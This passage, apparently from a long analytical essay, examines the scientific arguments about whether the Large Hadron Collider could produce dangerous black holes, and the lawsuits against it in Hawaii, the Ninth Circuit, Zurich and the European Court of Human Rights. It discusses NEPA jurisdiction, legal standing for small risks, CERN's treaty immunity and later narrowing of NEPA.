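Within weeks, Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that his figure for the power was too high by a factor of 10²³, and that a black hole of the size he described should emit about a tenth of a microwatt. They said he had applied ordinary space's relation between mass and size in a region where the extra dimension still mattered, so a scenario meant to have weaker radiation than normal had enormously stronger radiation. They also argued that radiation would not limit the black hole's growth inside a white dwarf, so their original bounds still applied.

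Plaga answered in a revised version that they had applied the standard formula, when the point of his paper was to use a different one. He had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms, but the problem is that this formula makes the black hole shine 10²³ times more brightly than the standard theory allows for its size. In 2009, Casadio, Harms and a colleague argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that they had assumed an extra dimension about one micrometre in size, when experiments allowed up to 44. He calculated that anything above about 15 micrometres could be dangerous.

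Plaga had a second objection, which Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address. Their calculation covered only black holes with at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody can reliably predict how lighter ones would behave. Plaga suggested that these lighter black holes might interact more weakly and pass through a white dwarf. He offered no theory in which they would pass through and still be dangerous to the Earth, so his objection is more a gap in the proof than evidence of a threat.

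His practical proposals did not depend on his being right. He wanted CERN to raise the collision energy in steps of no more than about a factor of two, to analyse more than the one collision in ten million it planned to record, and to design its detectors to identify a long-lived black hole immediately.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and his two colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were less concerned with any particular flaw than with the possibility that one existed. A safety study calculates the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

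P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The study supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and it looks solid enough that a reader sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in it. If the report is flawed, the reader puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The reader's overall estimate adds the two cases together. The case where the report is sound contributes about 0.000000001, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More precise calculations within the report would hardly change the total.

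Ord and colleagues had reasons to think one in a thousand was optimistic. An analysis of medical journals had estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Physicists had also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

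The RHIC's safety case had contained a mistake as well. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone still alive would find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still estimated the risk at below 10⁻¹² per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

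For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows a risk of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and wanted an interdisciplinary group to do further work before the collider ran.

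Ord and colleagues admitted that their numbers were only illustrative, since nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Giddings and Mangano offered several arguments, which lowers the estimated risk under the formula, because a mistake in the white dwarf calculation would not by itself make black holes stable or neutral. Ord and colleagues agreed that this made the case much stronger. To the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, they replied that nobody can describe how a dropped pencil might destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out.

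### What the collider's record adds

The LHC began colliding protons at 7 TeV in March 2010. CERN raised the energy to 8 TeV in 2012, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, just short of the design energy of 14 TeV. No disaster has followed, and neither of the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, has found a black hole. In 2018 the CMS collaboration reported a search for the sprays of particles that an evaporating black hole would produce. For some theories with large extra dimensions, the search ruled out black holes with minimum masses of up to 10.1 TeV. If the LHC had been making one black hole a second, as Landsberg described, the experiments could not have missed them.

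A search of this kind looks for black holes that evaporate, the harmless kind. Finding none could mean that the collider makes no black holes, or that the ones it makes never decay. A stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector unseen, and physicists could infer it only from momentum missing from the collision. Searches for missing momentum have also found nothing new, but they too can rule out only black holes made often enough to stand out from ordinary collisions.

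The Earth's survival since 2010 is stronger evidence against some feared mechanisms than others. Plaga's black hole would have had noticeable effects within a second of being trapped, so years of running the collider without incident are evidence against it, subject to Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors. Those years are almost no evidence against a black hole that needs tens of thousands of years to grow. White dwarfs remain much better evidence in that case because they have been exposed for far longer and astronomers on Earth could notice if distant ones were missing.

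The record also covers only the energies that the collider has reached. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to repeat much of the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, recalculating how many black holes it might make, how many the Earth would trap and what they would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars. They excluded stable black holes with an electric charge.

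## 2008 to 2010: the Hawaii suit and its appeal

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed a suit against the collider in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in Honolulu, on 21 March 2008, three months before CERN's new safety studies appeared. Wagner was the retired nuclear safety officer who had sued Brookhaven, and Sancho was a Spanish science writer with a home in Hawaii. The court lists both men as "pro se", meaning they acted without lawyers. They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, CERN and Fermilab, the American laboratory that supplied some of the collider's magnets. *Discover* magazine reported in 2008 that they wanted a restraining order against all four until the collider's safety was reviewed.

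The plaintiffs were mainly interested in the American defendants. One plaintiff told the *New York Times* that he had added CERN to the suit to save money and did not know whether it would appear in court (interview cited in Cuniberti, 2008, *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*).

In July 2008 the plaintiffs asked the court to hold CERN in default for failing to answer the complaint, and in August they asked for a permanent injunction against it. The Swiss embassy in Washington then wrote to the court that CERN disputed jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint. A plaintiff has to serve each defendant, which means delivering the complaint by a legally recognised method. Two years later, the appeals court found that the plaintiffs had still not served CERN properly.

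The American agencies moved to dismiss the suit on 24 June. Their evidence on safety came from CERN itself. Bruce Strauss, an Energy Department official, attached the new report by Ellis and colleagues to his declaration, and the agencies adopted its conclusion that there was no basis for concern.

Three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson, asked to submit a brief as amici curiae, outsiders who offer a court their views. Wilczek's 1999 letter had introduced the public to strangelets. Chief Judge Helen Gillmor at first rejected the brief because nothing in the papers proved that the three had taken part in it. They tried again with sworn statements, and she accepted the brief on 26 September, the day she decided the case. She wrote that she had considered it, but her reasoning did not depend on physics.

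Gillmor held a hearing on 2 September. Ashley Tan, who used the transcript for an article on a law review's blog, reports that Gillmor scolded both sides at length for procedural mistakes. The plaintiffs had filed their main reply a week late, and both sides had filed papers without permission. At the hearing, she also rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the US government had violated two European policy documents, one of them on the precautionary principle, holding that neither was part of American law.

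### Why the court had no jurisdiction

Gillmor began her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii by looking for a basis for jurisdiction, since the complaint did not identify one. She remarked that the plaintiffs seemed to think they had created federal jurisdiction simply by filing in a federal court. Federal courts can hear cases that arise under federal law, and the only federal law that might give her jurisdiction was NEPA. She could hear the case if the agencies had violated NEPA, but she had no jurisdiction if the law did not apply.

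NEPA requires an environmental impact statement only for a "major Federal action". Under the regulation then in force, this meant an action that might have major effects and was potentially subject to federal control and responsibility. The end of the world would clearly be a major effect, so the difficulty was showing that the collider was a federal action. For projects with several sponsors, courts decided this by looking at how much the government had paid and how much control it had, but they had never set a threshold for either. The size of the feared harm didn't affect this part of the test, so Gillmor could apply it to the collider as she would to a bridge or a logging road.

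The plaintiffs also had to prove that the court had jurisdiction. Because the agencies disputed the facts, Gillmor could not simply assume that the complaint was true. Sancho and Wagner had alleged a "partnership" between the United States and CERN, and at the hearing they disputed the agencies' account of how little control the United States had. But they submitted no substantial written evidence, so Gillmor had only the agencies' version to rely on.

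According to the agencies, a December 1997 agreement set out the American share of the work. The United States helped build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of its four detectors. The Energy Department spent $450 million and the National Science Foundation $81 million. Their combined $531 million was about 9.1 per cent of the total construction cost, which the agencies put at $5.84 billion. Gillmor compared this share with those in earlier Ninth Circuit rulings, which bound her.

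| Case | Federal share of the cost | Major federal action? |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends of the Earth v. Coleman* (1975) | 10% | No |
| *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008) | 9.1% | No |
| *Rattlesnake Coalition v. EPA* (2007) | 6% | No |
| *Ka Makani v. Department of Water Supply* (2002) | 1.6% | No |

All of these plaintiffs lost, so the cases show which federal shares are too small but not what share would be large enough. The federal share of the collider's cost was near the top of the range but still below one that the Ninth Circuit had already found insufficient. The true share may have been lower, since Gillmor noted that other materials put the total cost far above $5 billion. Tan gives $8 billion, which would make the American share 6.6 per cent. Half a billion dollars counted as a small contribution because the test compares federal money with the total, and others had spent ten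 times as much on the project.

The National Science Foundation also planned to provide another $87 million for the detectors, and the Energy Department had budgeted about $63 million for the 2008 fiscal year and $72 million for 2009. Gillmor excluded this money, relying on the 1975 ruling that money a project may receive later is not yet an irreversible commitment.

This is the least convincing part of the order. In the 1975 case, a project might have qualified for federal funds at some point, whereas here the agencies had already put specific sums in their budgets. The 2008 fiscal year had four days left when Gillmor ruled, so the department had presumably spent much of the $63 million. Her approach also left very little for a NEPA study to influence, because she did not count the operating money, which was the main American contribution still to come. The American magnets and detector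 parts were already finished and in Geneva, and she noted elsewhere that NEPA requires no statement for an action an agency has already carried out.

The result would probably have been the same if she had, because the plaintiffs also lost on control. The 1997 agreement gave CERN sole responsibility for building, running and managing the collider and gave the United States no part in its financial or policy decisions. In earlier cases, courts had found no major federal action where federal officials sat on a technical advisory panel, or where the government could not meaningfully influence the construction of a logging road. An observer on CERN's council had no more influence than the officials in those cases. Gillmor saw no reason to apply a different test to an international project. A California court had used the same two factors in 2007, when environmental groups challenged two federal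 agencies that were financing oil, coal and gas projects abroad.

The judge concluded that the collider was not a major federal action and that the court had no subject-matter jurisdiction, so she did not need to rule on the agencies' other defences. One was that the plaintiffs had sued too late. Claims against the US government generally expire after six years. According to Tan, the government argued that any duty to study the collider arose in 1997 or 1998, when the agencies committed themselves to it. On that view, the deadline passed in 2004 at the latest. Physicists had first described the collider as a possible source of black holes only about three years earlier, and CERN's first safety report dates from 2003.

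### A debate for the political process

At the end of the order, Gillmor wrote that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists" about what the collider might do, and that this "extremely complex debate" concerned more people than just the physicists. But she said that Congress, which had provided more than $500 million for the machine, had not intended NEPA to bring that debate into federal court. She quoted a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that NEPA does not give citizens "a general opportunity to air their policy objections". In that case, people living near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had objected to restarting one of its reactors.

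The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Doomsday suit dismissed* (2008) pointed out that Gillmor had not addressed whether the collider was dangerous. Her remark about scientists also should not count as a finding that they were seriously divided, because she had no need to choose between the plaintiffs' claim that competing theories existed and the government's report, which found no danger.

The judge advised using the political process, but she did not discuss the fact that Congress had no more power over CERN than the agencies did. Congress could cut off American money, but an American who took the question there would have faced the same difficulty as in court.

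Cuniberti, who writes on conflicts between legal systems, was disappointed that the order did not address which country's courts should hear a case about the end of the world. Gillmor had decided only that a federal court could not hear this claim. She had not considered other possible grounds for federal jurisdiction, such as that some defendants were federal bodies, because the plaintiffs had not raised them. Cuniberti added that an American state court might still have had jurisdiction. But in any court, Sancho and Wagner would have needed to identify a law that someone was breaking. They never sought an injunction against negligence, which does not depend on NEPA.

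The ruling made no practical difference that autumn because the collider had broken down after starting at low power on 10 September. The *Star-Bulletin* reported that repairs and a planned winter break would delay its full start until spring.

### The appeal

Wagner appealed. In April 2009 the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) posted a summary of a new brief on behalf of physicists, including two Nobel laureates. The physicists complained that Wagner's side had misread their earlier brief as support for the suit. They argued that the feared harm was speculative and had no geographical link to the United States. They also argued that the country was paying only about a tenth of the collider's cost and could not stop it by withdrawing its money.

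Three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in Honolulu on 17 June 2010 and rejected it on 24 August in a three-page memorandum. By then the collider was running at 3.5 TeV per beam, half its design energy (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). The judges marked their decision as unpublished, so it does not generally bind later courts.

The panel held that Wagner lacked standing, a question Gillmor had left open, because he failed all three parts of the test. An appeals court may uphold a ruling for any reason the record supports, and the panel did not discuss federal funding shares or the meaning of a major federal action.

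He had not shown an injury in fact. He alleged a procedural wrong, the government's failure to write a study, but the panel held that even someone with a procedural complaint must face a "credible threat of harm". In the panel's view, he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". The panel was quoting that phrase, as the quotation marks in the decision reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* show. It ruled that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough.

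The panel added that even if he had shown an injury, he could not show causation. CERN had proposed and built the collider, and the United States had no control over it, so any destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the missing environmental impact statement.

Wagner's suit also failed on redressability, for a similar reason. CERN owned and operated the collider but was not a party to the case, so the machine would keep running whatever the court ordered the Department of Energy to do.

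The panel's reasoning is more persuasive on causation and redressability than on injury. American courts make some allowance for people who complain about a missing study. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the source of the panel's three-part test, the Supreme Court said that someone living beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing impact statement without proving that it would persuade the agency to refuse a licence. But the agency in that example has the power to refuse, and no American agency had that power over the LHC, whatever a study found.

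The panel did not address another argument the government had made at the 2008 hearing. The government had said that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider could harm him only by destroying the whole world. This argument is legally weak. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), an injury can be personal even if many people suffer it. The rule against general grievances applies to abstract harms, such as an unmet wish to see the government obey the law. Even the Supreme Court justices who favoured a strict rule accepted that each victim of a mass accident suffers an injury of his own, and the same would presumably be true of people killed by a black hole from the collider.

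### How small a risk counts as an injury

The panel did not estimate how likely the harm Wagner feared was, or say what probability would have been high enough. "Speculative" could therefore mean either that the risk was too small or that he had no acceptable evidence of its size. Other American rulings suggest that the lack of evidence was the greater problem.

The panel took the phrase "credible threat of harm" from the Ninth Circuit's *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States of America* (2002). California farmers feared that the government's plan for running a reservoir would leave their irrigation water too salty for their crops. The water had not yet exceeded the legal salt limit, but a government engineer's model of the plan, based on 71 years of water records, implied that it would be too salty in about 16 per cent of the months when the farmers needed it. The court allowed them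 to sue, reasoning that the right to sue early is especially important for environmental damage because money often cannot repair it. One judge dissented and called the farmers' fear speculation, since the government had promised to keep the water within the limit.

In that ruling, the Ninth Circuit also quoted with approval from the Seventh Circuit's *Village of Elk Grove Village v. James E. Evans* (1993). A flood-prone village in Illinois had sued over a permit for a radio tower whose concrete base would stand on a creek's floodplain, leaving less ground to absorb the water. Richard Posner, who later attempted a cost-benefit analysis of the Brookhaven collider, wrote that "even a small probability of injury" is enough to sue, provided that the court's order would reduce that probability. He did not say how small, and the village did not win because the broadcaster dropped its plans, leaving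 the court nothing to decide. Cooke (2011) describes a later ruling in which Posner applied the same principle, letting a conservation group challenge a permit affecting wetlands because its members would probably lose some of the pleasure of watching wildlife.

Neither case involved probabilities close to those in the collider debate. The best comparison is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 2006. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed farmers to keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Thinner ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer. An expert for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expected the EPA's decision to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin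 cancers.

In March 2006 the court dismissed the group's case because, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the judges found the extra risk to its members too speculative. They had calculated the risk per year and found it trivial, but they changed their minds in August after the EPA's own expert told them that lifetime risk was the better measure. The lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer was 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's figures and 1 in 200,000 by the pesticide industry's. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the EPA's decision. They held that this was enough for the group to sue, but declined to say whether courts should use a numerical test at all. The group then lost on the merits.

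Other courts have been much stricter. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Shain v. Veneman* summarises a 2004 case in which the Eighth Circuit refused to hear a landowner's objection to a sewage plant that would worsen flooding on his land in a 100-year flood. The court reasoned that such a flood was speculative and might not come while he owned the land. A 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, or about 26 per cent over thirty years. These odds are thousands of times higher than those the D.C. Circuit accepted for skin cancer.

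A year after the skin cancer case, the D.C. Circuit tightened its approach. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted a stronger safety rule for monitors that warn drivers about underinflated tyres. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial overall probability of harm, and that courts should read "substantial" very strictly. He did not think it helped to add up the remote risks to each of the group's 130,000 members. A looser test would let almost anyone challenge almost any regulation, since most regulations slightly change somebody's chance of injury. Like Gillmor later, he thought that Congress and the executive should deal with remote dangers. But the court did not dismiss Public Citizen's case immediately. It asked for more information, because the group's estimate of preventable injuries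 appeared only in its legal briefs.

The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), decided while Wagner's appeal was pending. It refused to let an environmental group sue merely because some of its many members would probably suffer harm. Mank (2010) expected the ruling to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had long been more generous than the D.C. Circuit to plaintiffs with procedural complaints. The panel in Wagner's case did not cite *Summers*, so it is hard to tell whether the ruling influenced the judges.

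In these cases, courts measure a risk by its effect on the plaintiff, which understates a global catastrophe. If the collider had carried a 1 in 129,000 chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would have matched that in the skin cancer case, but the expected number of deaths among 6.5 billion people would have been about 50,000. Ord and colleagues supposed that society might tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, which implies a risk limit about fifty times lower than 1 in 129,000. A collider could therefore be far too dangerous by their standard while exposing each person to much less risk than the D.C. Circuit had accepted.

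The D.C. Circuit's inference about members also does not hold for a black hole. Skin cancers strike people more or less independently, so a group of half a million can expect a few cases. A black hole would kill all of the members or none of them, so the probability that at least one member is harmed is no higher for a large group than for a single person.

But Wagner's more immediate problem was that he had no accepted figure for the risk. In the irrigation case the numbers came from the government's own engineer, and in the skin cancer case both sides relied on a model that the EPA's expert had built. The official risk from the collider was zero. Physicists had published bounds on the risk for Brookhaven, but these were not estimates and could not supply the missing figure. Anyone who fears an unprecedented disaster from a collider or an AI system is at the same disadvantage, because there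 are no past accidents to count. If a court insists on a calculated probability, it will often be asking for something that nobody can produce, but without one it has little to distinguish a serious warning from an imaginary one.

### What a win would have brought

If the Ninth Circuit had accepted Wagner's arguments, it would probably have sent the case back to the district court in Honolulu, where the agencies still had other defences. If those had failed, NEPA would have required the agencies to examine the collider's effects, but not necessarily to write a full environmental impact statement.

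Under the rules Gillmor described, an agency that is unsure whether it needs a full statement can write a shorter environmental assessment. If the assessment shows no significant effect, the agency issues that finding and its duty ends. The Energy Department had already told the court that the collider was completely safe and had submitted CERN's report to prove it. It could easily have reached the same conclusion in an assessment.

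A full environmental impact statement would have been more useful to the critics. Tan reports that they wanted time for the public to review and comment on the study. The agencies would also have had to discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risk, which might have included Plaga's suggestion to raise the energy in small steps. But NEPA does not require an agency to choose the safest option, and even an agency that favored Plaga's plan could only have recommended it to CERN.

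A judge might have stopped the agencies from spending more money or sending more scientists while they wrote the study. CERN would have lost some operating funds and expertise, but it would still have had the American magnets. At most, Sancho and Wagner could realistically have won a public review of the danger by a government outside CERN's membership. That would have had some value, since CERN had appointed both groups that assessed the collider's safety, but it would not have given them the shutdown they wanted.

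### How NEPA has narrowed since

A similar suit would be harder to bring today. In June 2023, Congress added a definition of "major Federal action" to NEPA itself. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code now defines the term as an action that the responsible agency "determines is subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". Under the regulation that Gillmor applied, an action only had to be potentially subject to federal control.

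Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. Spies and a co-author argued in a commentary that most of the 2023 amendments codified existing practice and would have a limited effect. Legal Planet's *On the Perils of Hasty Drafting* (2023) called the new definition's meaning "completely obscure". It also reported that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, had warned that oil and gas pipelines might no longer be covered. For a collider, the most important change may be that the department that funds an experiment would itself decide, at least at first, whether it has enough control over the experiment for NEPA to apply.

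Congress also excluded some actions, including non-federal projects with little or no federal funding, and projects with little or no federal involvement whose outcome the agency cannot control. The LHC would very probably fall under the exclusion for lack of control, even if $531 million were too much to count as minimal funding. Another exclusion covers activities whose effects lie entirely outside the United States. It would have applied to the feared helium explosion near Geneva, but not to the destruction of the Earth.

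The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA further on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted approval for a railway in the Uinta Basin, but the D.C. Circuit had found the environmental review inadequate. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the justices reversed this decision 8–0. They held that courts must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and that the railway's regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects that the line might serve.

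Kavanaugh wrote the opinion. Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025) quotes his description of NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He complained that the courts had let a modest 1970 law become an obstacle to building. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result but thought it followed from earlier cases. The law firm Fredrikson therefore expected lower courts to differ over how much had changed.

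The ruling would have hurt Sancho and Wagner in several ways. A judge who owes an agency substantial deference is unlikely to reject a study because it relies on CERN's physicists. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* reports that the justices also reaffirmed a 2004 rule that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. The American agencies had no authority to prevent a collision at CERN. The justices also accepted that a court can send a flawed review back to the agency without cancelling the project's approval in the meantime, so even a successful plaintiff might not get the pause that was once the main benefit of winning a NEPA case.

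Plaintiffs in newer cases say that the agencies have gone further. In December 2025, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) accused the Interior Department of adopting procedures that make public involvement almost entirely optional. Hill, Sanders and colleagues' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* challenges the Energy Department, which Wagner also sued, over its funding for an aluminium smelter. It alleges that the department used a categorical exclusion, an exemption for types of action that normally do little environmental harm, before anyone had chosen a site.

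## 2008: the Swiss suit and the European Court of Human Rights

Schröter, the German citizen living in Zurich, sued CERN itself. Johnson dates her suit in the Zurich district court to 3 June 2008, under a German title meaning "action concerning the endangerment of my life". Unlike the American agencies in the Hawaii case, CERN could have obeyed an order to keep the collider switched off. But the court dismissed the suit without considering the danger, because a treaty protects CERN from legal process in Switzerland.

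### What the treaties protect

The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), a treaty from the year after CERN's founding, makes CERN immune from every form of legal action unless its council, or someone the council has appointed, formally waives the immunity. It also bars Swiss officials from entering CERN's grounds without the director-general's consent and makes CERN's archives inviolable. Even a judge who had got round the immunity could not have sent in an inspector or seized a safety file.

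France granted similar protection in a 1972 agreement. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that the government wanted to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss rules because CERN was about to expand across the border. A 2004 protocol extended the immunity to the other member states that ratified it. According to CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004), this gave CERN the standing that bodies such as the European Space Agency already had in all their member states.

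The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organisation* (2007) allows a few exceptions to CERN's immunity. Apart from a waiver, the main one covers road accidents, so someone hit by a CERN van can sue for damages. Without a waiver, someone who expects the collider to destroy the Earth cannot sue. The older Swiss treaty, which prevails over the protocol if the two conflict, has no exception for road accidents.

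A dispute over the collider's tunnel shows how strictly Swiss judges apply the treaty. In 1983, CERN hired five companies to dig the tunnel for an earlier machine. The companies later claimed 430 million Swiss francs for extra costs. Arbitrators awarded them 45 million, and the companies asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, to annul the award. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992), the court refused to hear the appeal. A foreign state can lose its immunity when it acts commercially, for example by ordering a building. The court held that this exception does not apply to international organisations and that CERN's immunity was absolute. That ruling left the Zurich court little choice but to recognise CERN's immunity.

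### Arbitration instead of a court

The tribunal said that CERN has a duty, in return for its immunity, to provide another way of settling disputes. The Swiss treaty requires CERN to make suitable arrangements for settling disputes over contracts and other private-law matters. Johnson reports that the French treaty requires arbitration for disputes that do not concern contracts. In 2009 he knew of no opponent of the collider who had demanded arbitration, and he thought doing so might well be pointless because CERN would control the form of the proceedings.

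The protocol partly answers this objection. CERN may choose the method, but the method must follow due process and lead to a "timely, fair, impartial and binding settlement". The harder problem is that the duty may not cover a feared catastrophe. It applies to disputes over damage that CERN has caused and to "any other non-contractual liability", so a plaintiff would have to argue that a risk of future harm already creates a liability. If CERN refused to arbitrate, she could not take the refusal to an international tribunal, because the protocol reserves that step for member states.

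The treaties also let Switzerland take any precautions its security requires, although it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit and try to agree on the measures. France has the same right, and the protocol extends it to every state that has joined. A government that believed in the danger could therefore have acted, so governments were the obvious targets once a suit against CERN had failed. Schröter turned to the German courts, which later set a test for apocalyptic risk. Other critics applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

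### Three days in Strasbourg

The Strasbourg court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. CERN has not signed the Convention and cannot be a defendant there, but all 20 of its member states in 2008 had signed it. The court registered the critics' application as *Goritschnig v. Austria*, no. 41028/08.

Markus Goritschnig was the spokesman for the group LHC-Kritik. Science 2.0 reports that the application had three main signatories, one each from Switzerland, Germany and Austria. Adrian Hollaender, a professor of international law, wrote the legal arguments. Sources disagree on whether Otto Rössler took part. Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* lists him among the group behind the complaint, but the Science 2.0 blogger, who had spoken to him, wrote that he was not involved in the court action, although it relied heavily on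 his theory.

The applicants filed on 26 August 2008, fifteen days before CERN planned to send the first beam around the ring. They complained that the collider violated the right to life. Their scientific case focused on micro black holes and included Plaga's paper, which was about two weeks old and therefore too recent for CERN's June safety report to have considered. The case also included the supposed helium explosion. According to an earlier post on Science 2.0, they wanted the collider shut down until the court had ruled, and deliberately left out the milder option of limiting its energy to about that of the Tevatron. They told Swissinfo that they hoped to start a debate about such experiments.

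On 29 August, the court refused to order interim measures. Johnson, who obtained a copy of the decision, describes it as a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. CERN welcomed the result. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported in its first sentence that the court had rejected the complaint, but later noted that the court still had to decide on the right to life. Goritschnig made the same point, and a court spokeswoman said the proceedings would probably take several years.

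No account of the litigation records how the application ended. In those years, committees of three judges rejected most applications to the court in short, unpublished letters, so this one may well have ended the same way. An obvious weakness was that applicants must normally try their own country's courts first, and Johnson's list of the collider suits contains none in Austria.

### What the court asks for before it intervenes

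The court typically orders interim measures, under Rule 39 of its rules, to stop a government from deporting someone to a country where they may be tortured or killed. The applicant must face an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The destruction of the Earth would be irreparable, but the applicants also had to show that it was likely and imminent enough to justify an emergency order. On 10 September, CERN planned only to circulate a beam at low energy, and the collisions that worried the critics would come later. The court gave no reasons for its refusal, so nobody can tell whether it doubted the danger, the urgency or something else.

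The European Court's earlier rulings on nuclear power suggest that the applicants would have struggled at a full hearing too. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), ten people living near the Mühleberg nuclear plant objected when the Swiss government extended the plant's licence by ten years and let it raise its power by 10 per cent. No Swiss court could review the decision, and the residents argued that this denied them a fair hearing. The judges rejected the complaint by 12 votes to 8 because the residents had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

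Dissenting judges thought this standard was too strict for people who wanted a court to examine a danger before it harmed them. But the majority's view prevailed again in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), a case about the Beznau nuclear plant. The court held, by 12 votes to 5, that the residents were really objecting to nuclear power in general. It considered the use of nuclear power a policy question for each country to decide democratically, much as Gillmor later left the collider debate to the political process.

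Both rulings concern the right to a court hearing, so they do not directly define the right to life. Under them, someone in Schröter's position would have to prove a specific and imminent danger to get a hearing, even though the hearing is meant to determine whether that danger exists.

*Tauira and Others v. France* (1995) is closer to the collider case because the applicants feared the effects of planned experiments. They lived in French Polynesia and wanted to stop France's last nuclear tests there. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications for the court, held that they were not victims in the Convention's sense. The German-language article *Gerichtliche Kontrolle von Atombewilligungen* (1999) explains that the Commission saw no sufficient link between the potential danger of the tests and the illnesses the applicants feared. The Commission accepted that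 someone could in principle complain about a future violation, but it wanted convincing evidence, not mere suspicion, that the violation was likely. Everyone in that case agreed that nuclear explosions release dangerous radiation, whereas the collider's critics first had to show that their black holes could exist.

The court is much more willing to blame a government that has ignored a warning from experts. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. An official report had warned of this danger two years earlier, and the judges found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The collider's critics could offer Plaga's paper and Rössler's theory as warnings, but the governments had a safety report that found no danger. The Turkish case would have helped the critics only if they had persuaded the court to take their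 experts as seriously as CERN's.

### Whether the climate ruling helps

In April 2024, the court ruled in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. The case seems promising for anyone who fears a catastrophe, because the harm from climate change would affect everyone and much of it lies in the future. The association had about 2,000 members, all older women, a third of them over 75, according to the Humanistische Union's *Klimaschutz als Menschenrecht*. The judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, which in their view includes protection from serious effects of climate change on health and well-being. They also found that the Swiss courts had violated the association's right to a hearing by not taking its claims seriously.

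The ruling did not make it easier for individuals to sue. The court rejected the claims of four women who had joined the case, because individuals can sue only if they are highly exposed to the effects of climate change and urgently need protection. As the Humanistische Union points out, the court refused to let people bring cases simply on behalf of the public. Associations can sue if they have a suitable purpose and represent affected people, but the judges designed this rule for climate change and explained at length why climate cases are unusual.

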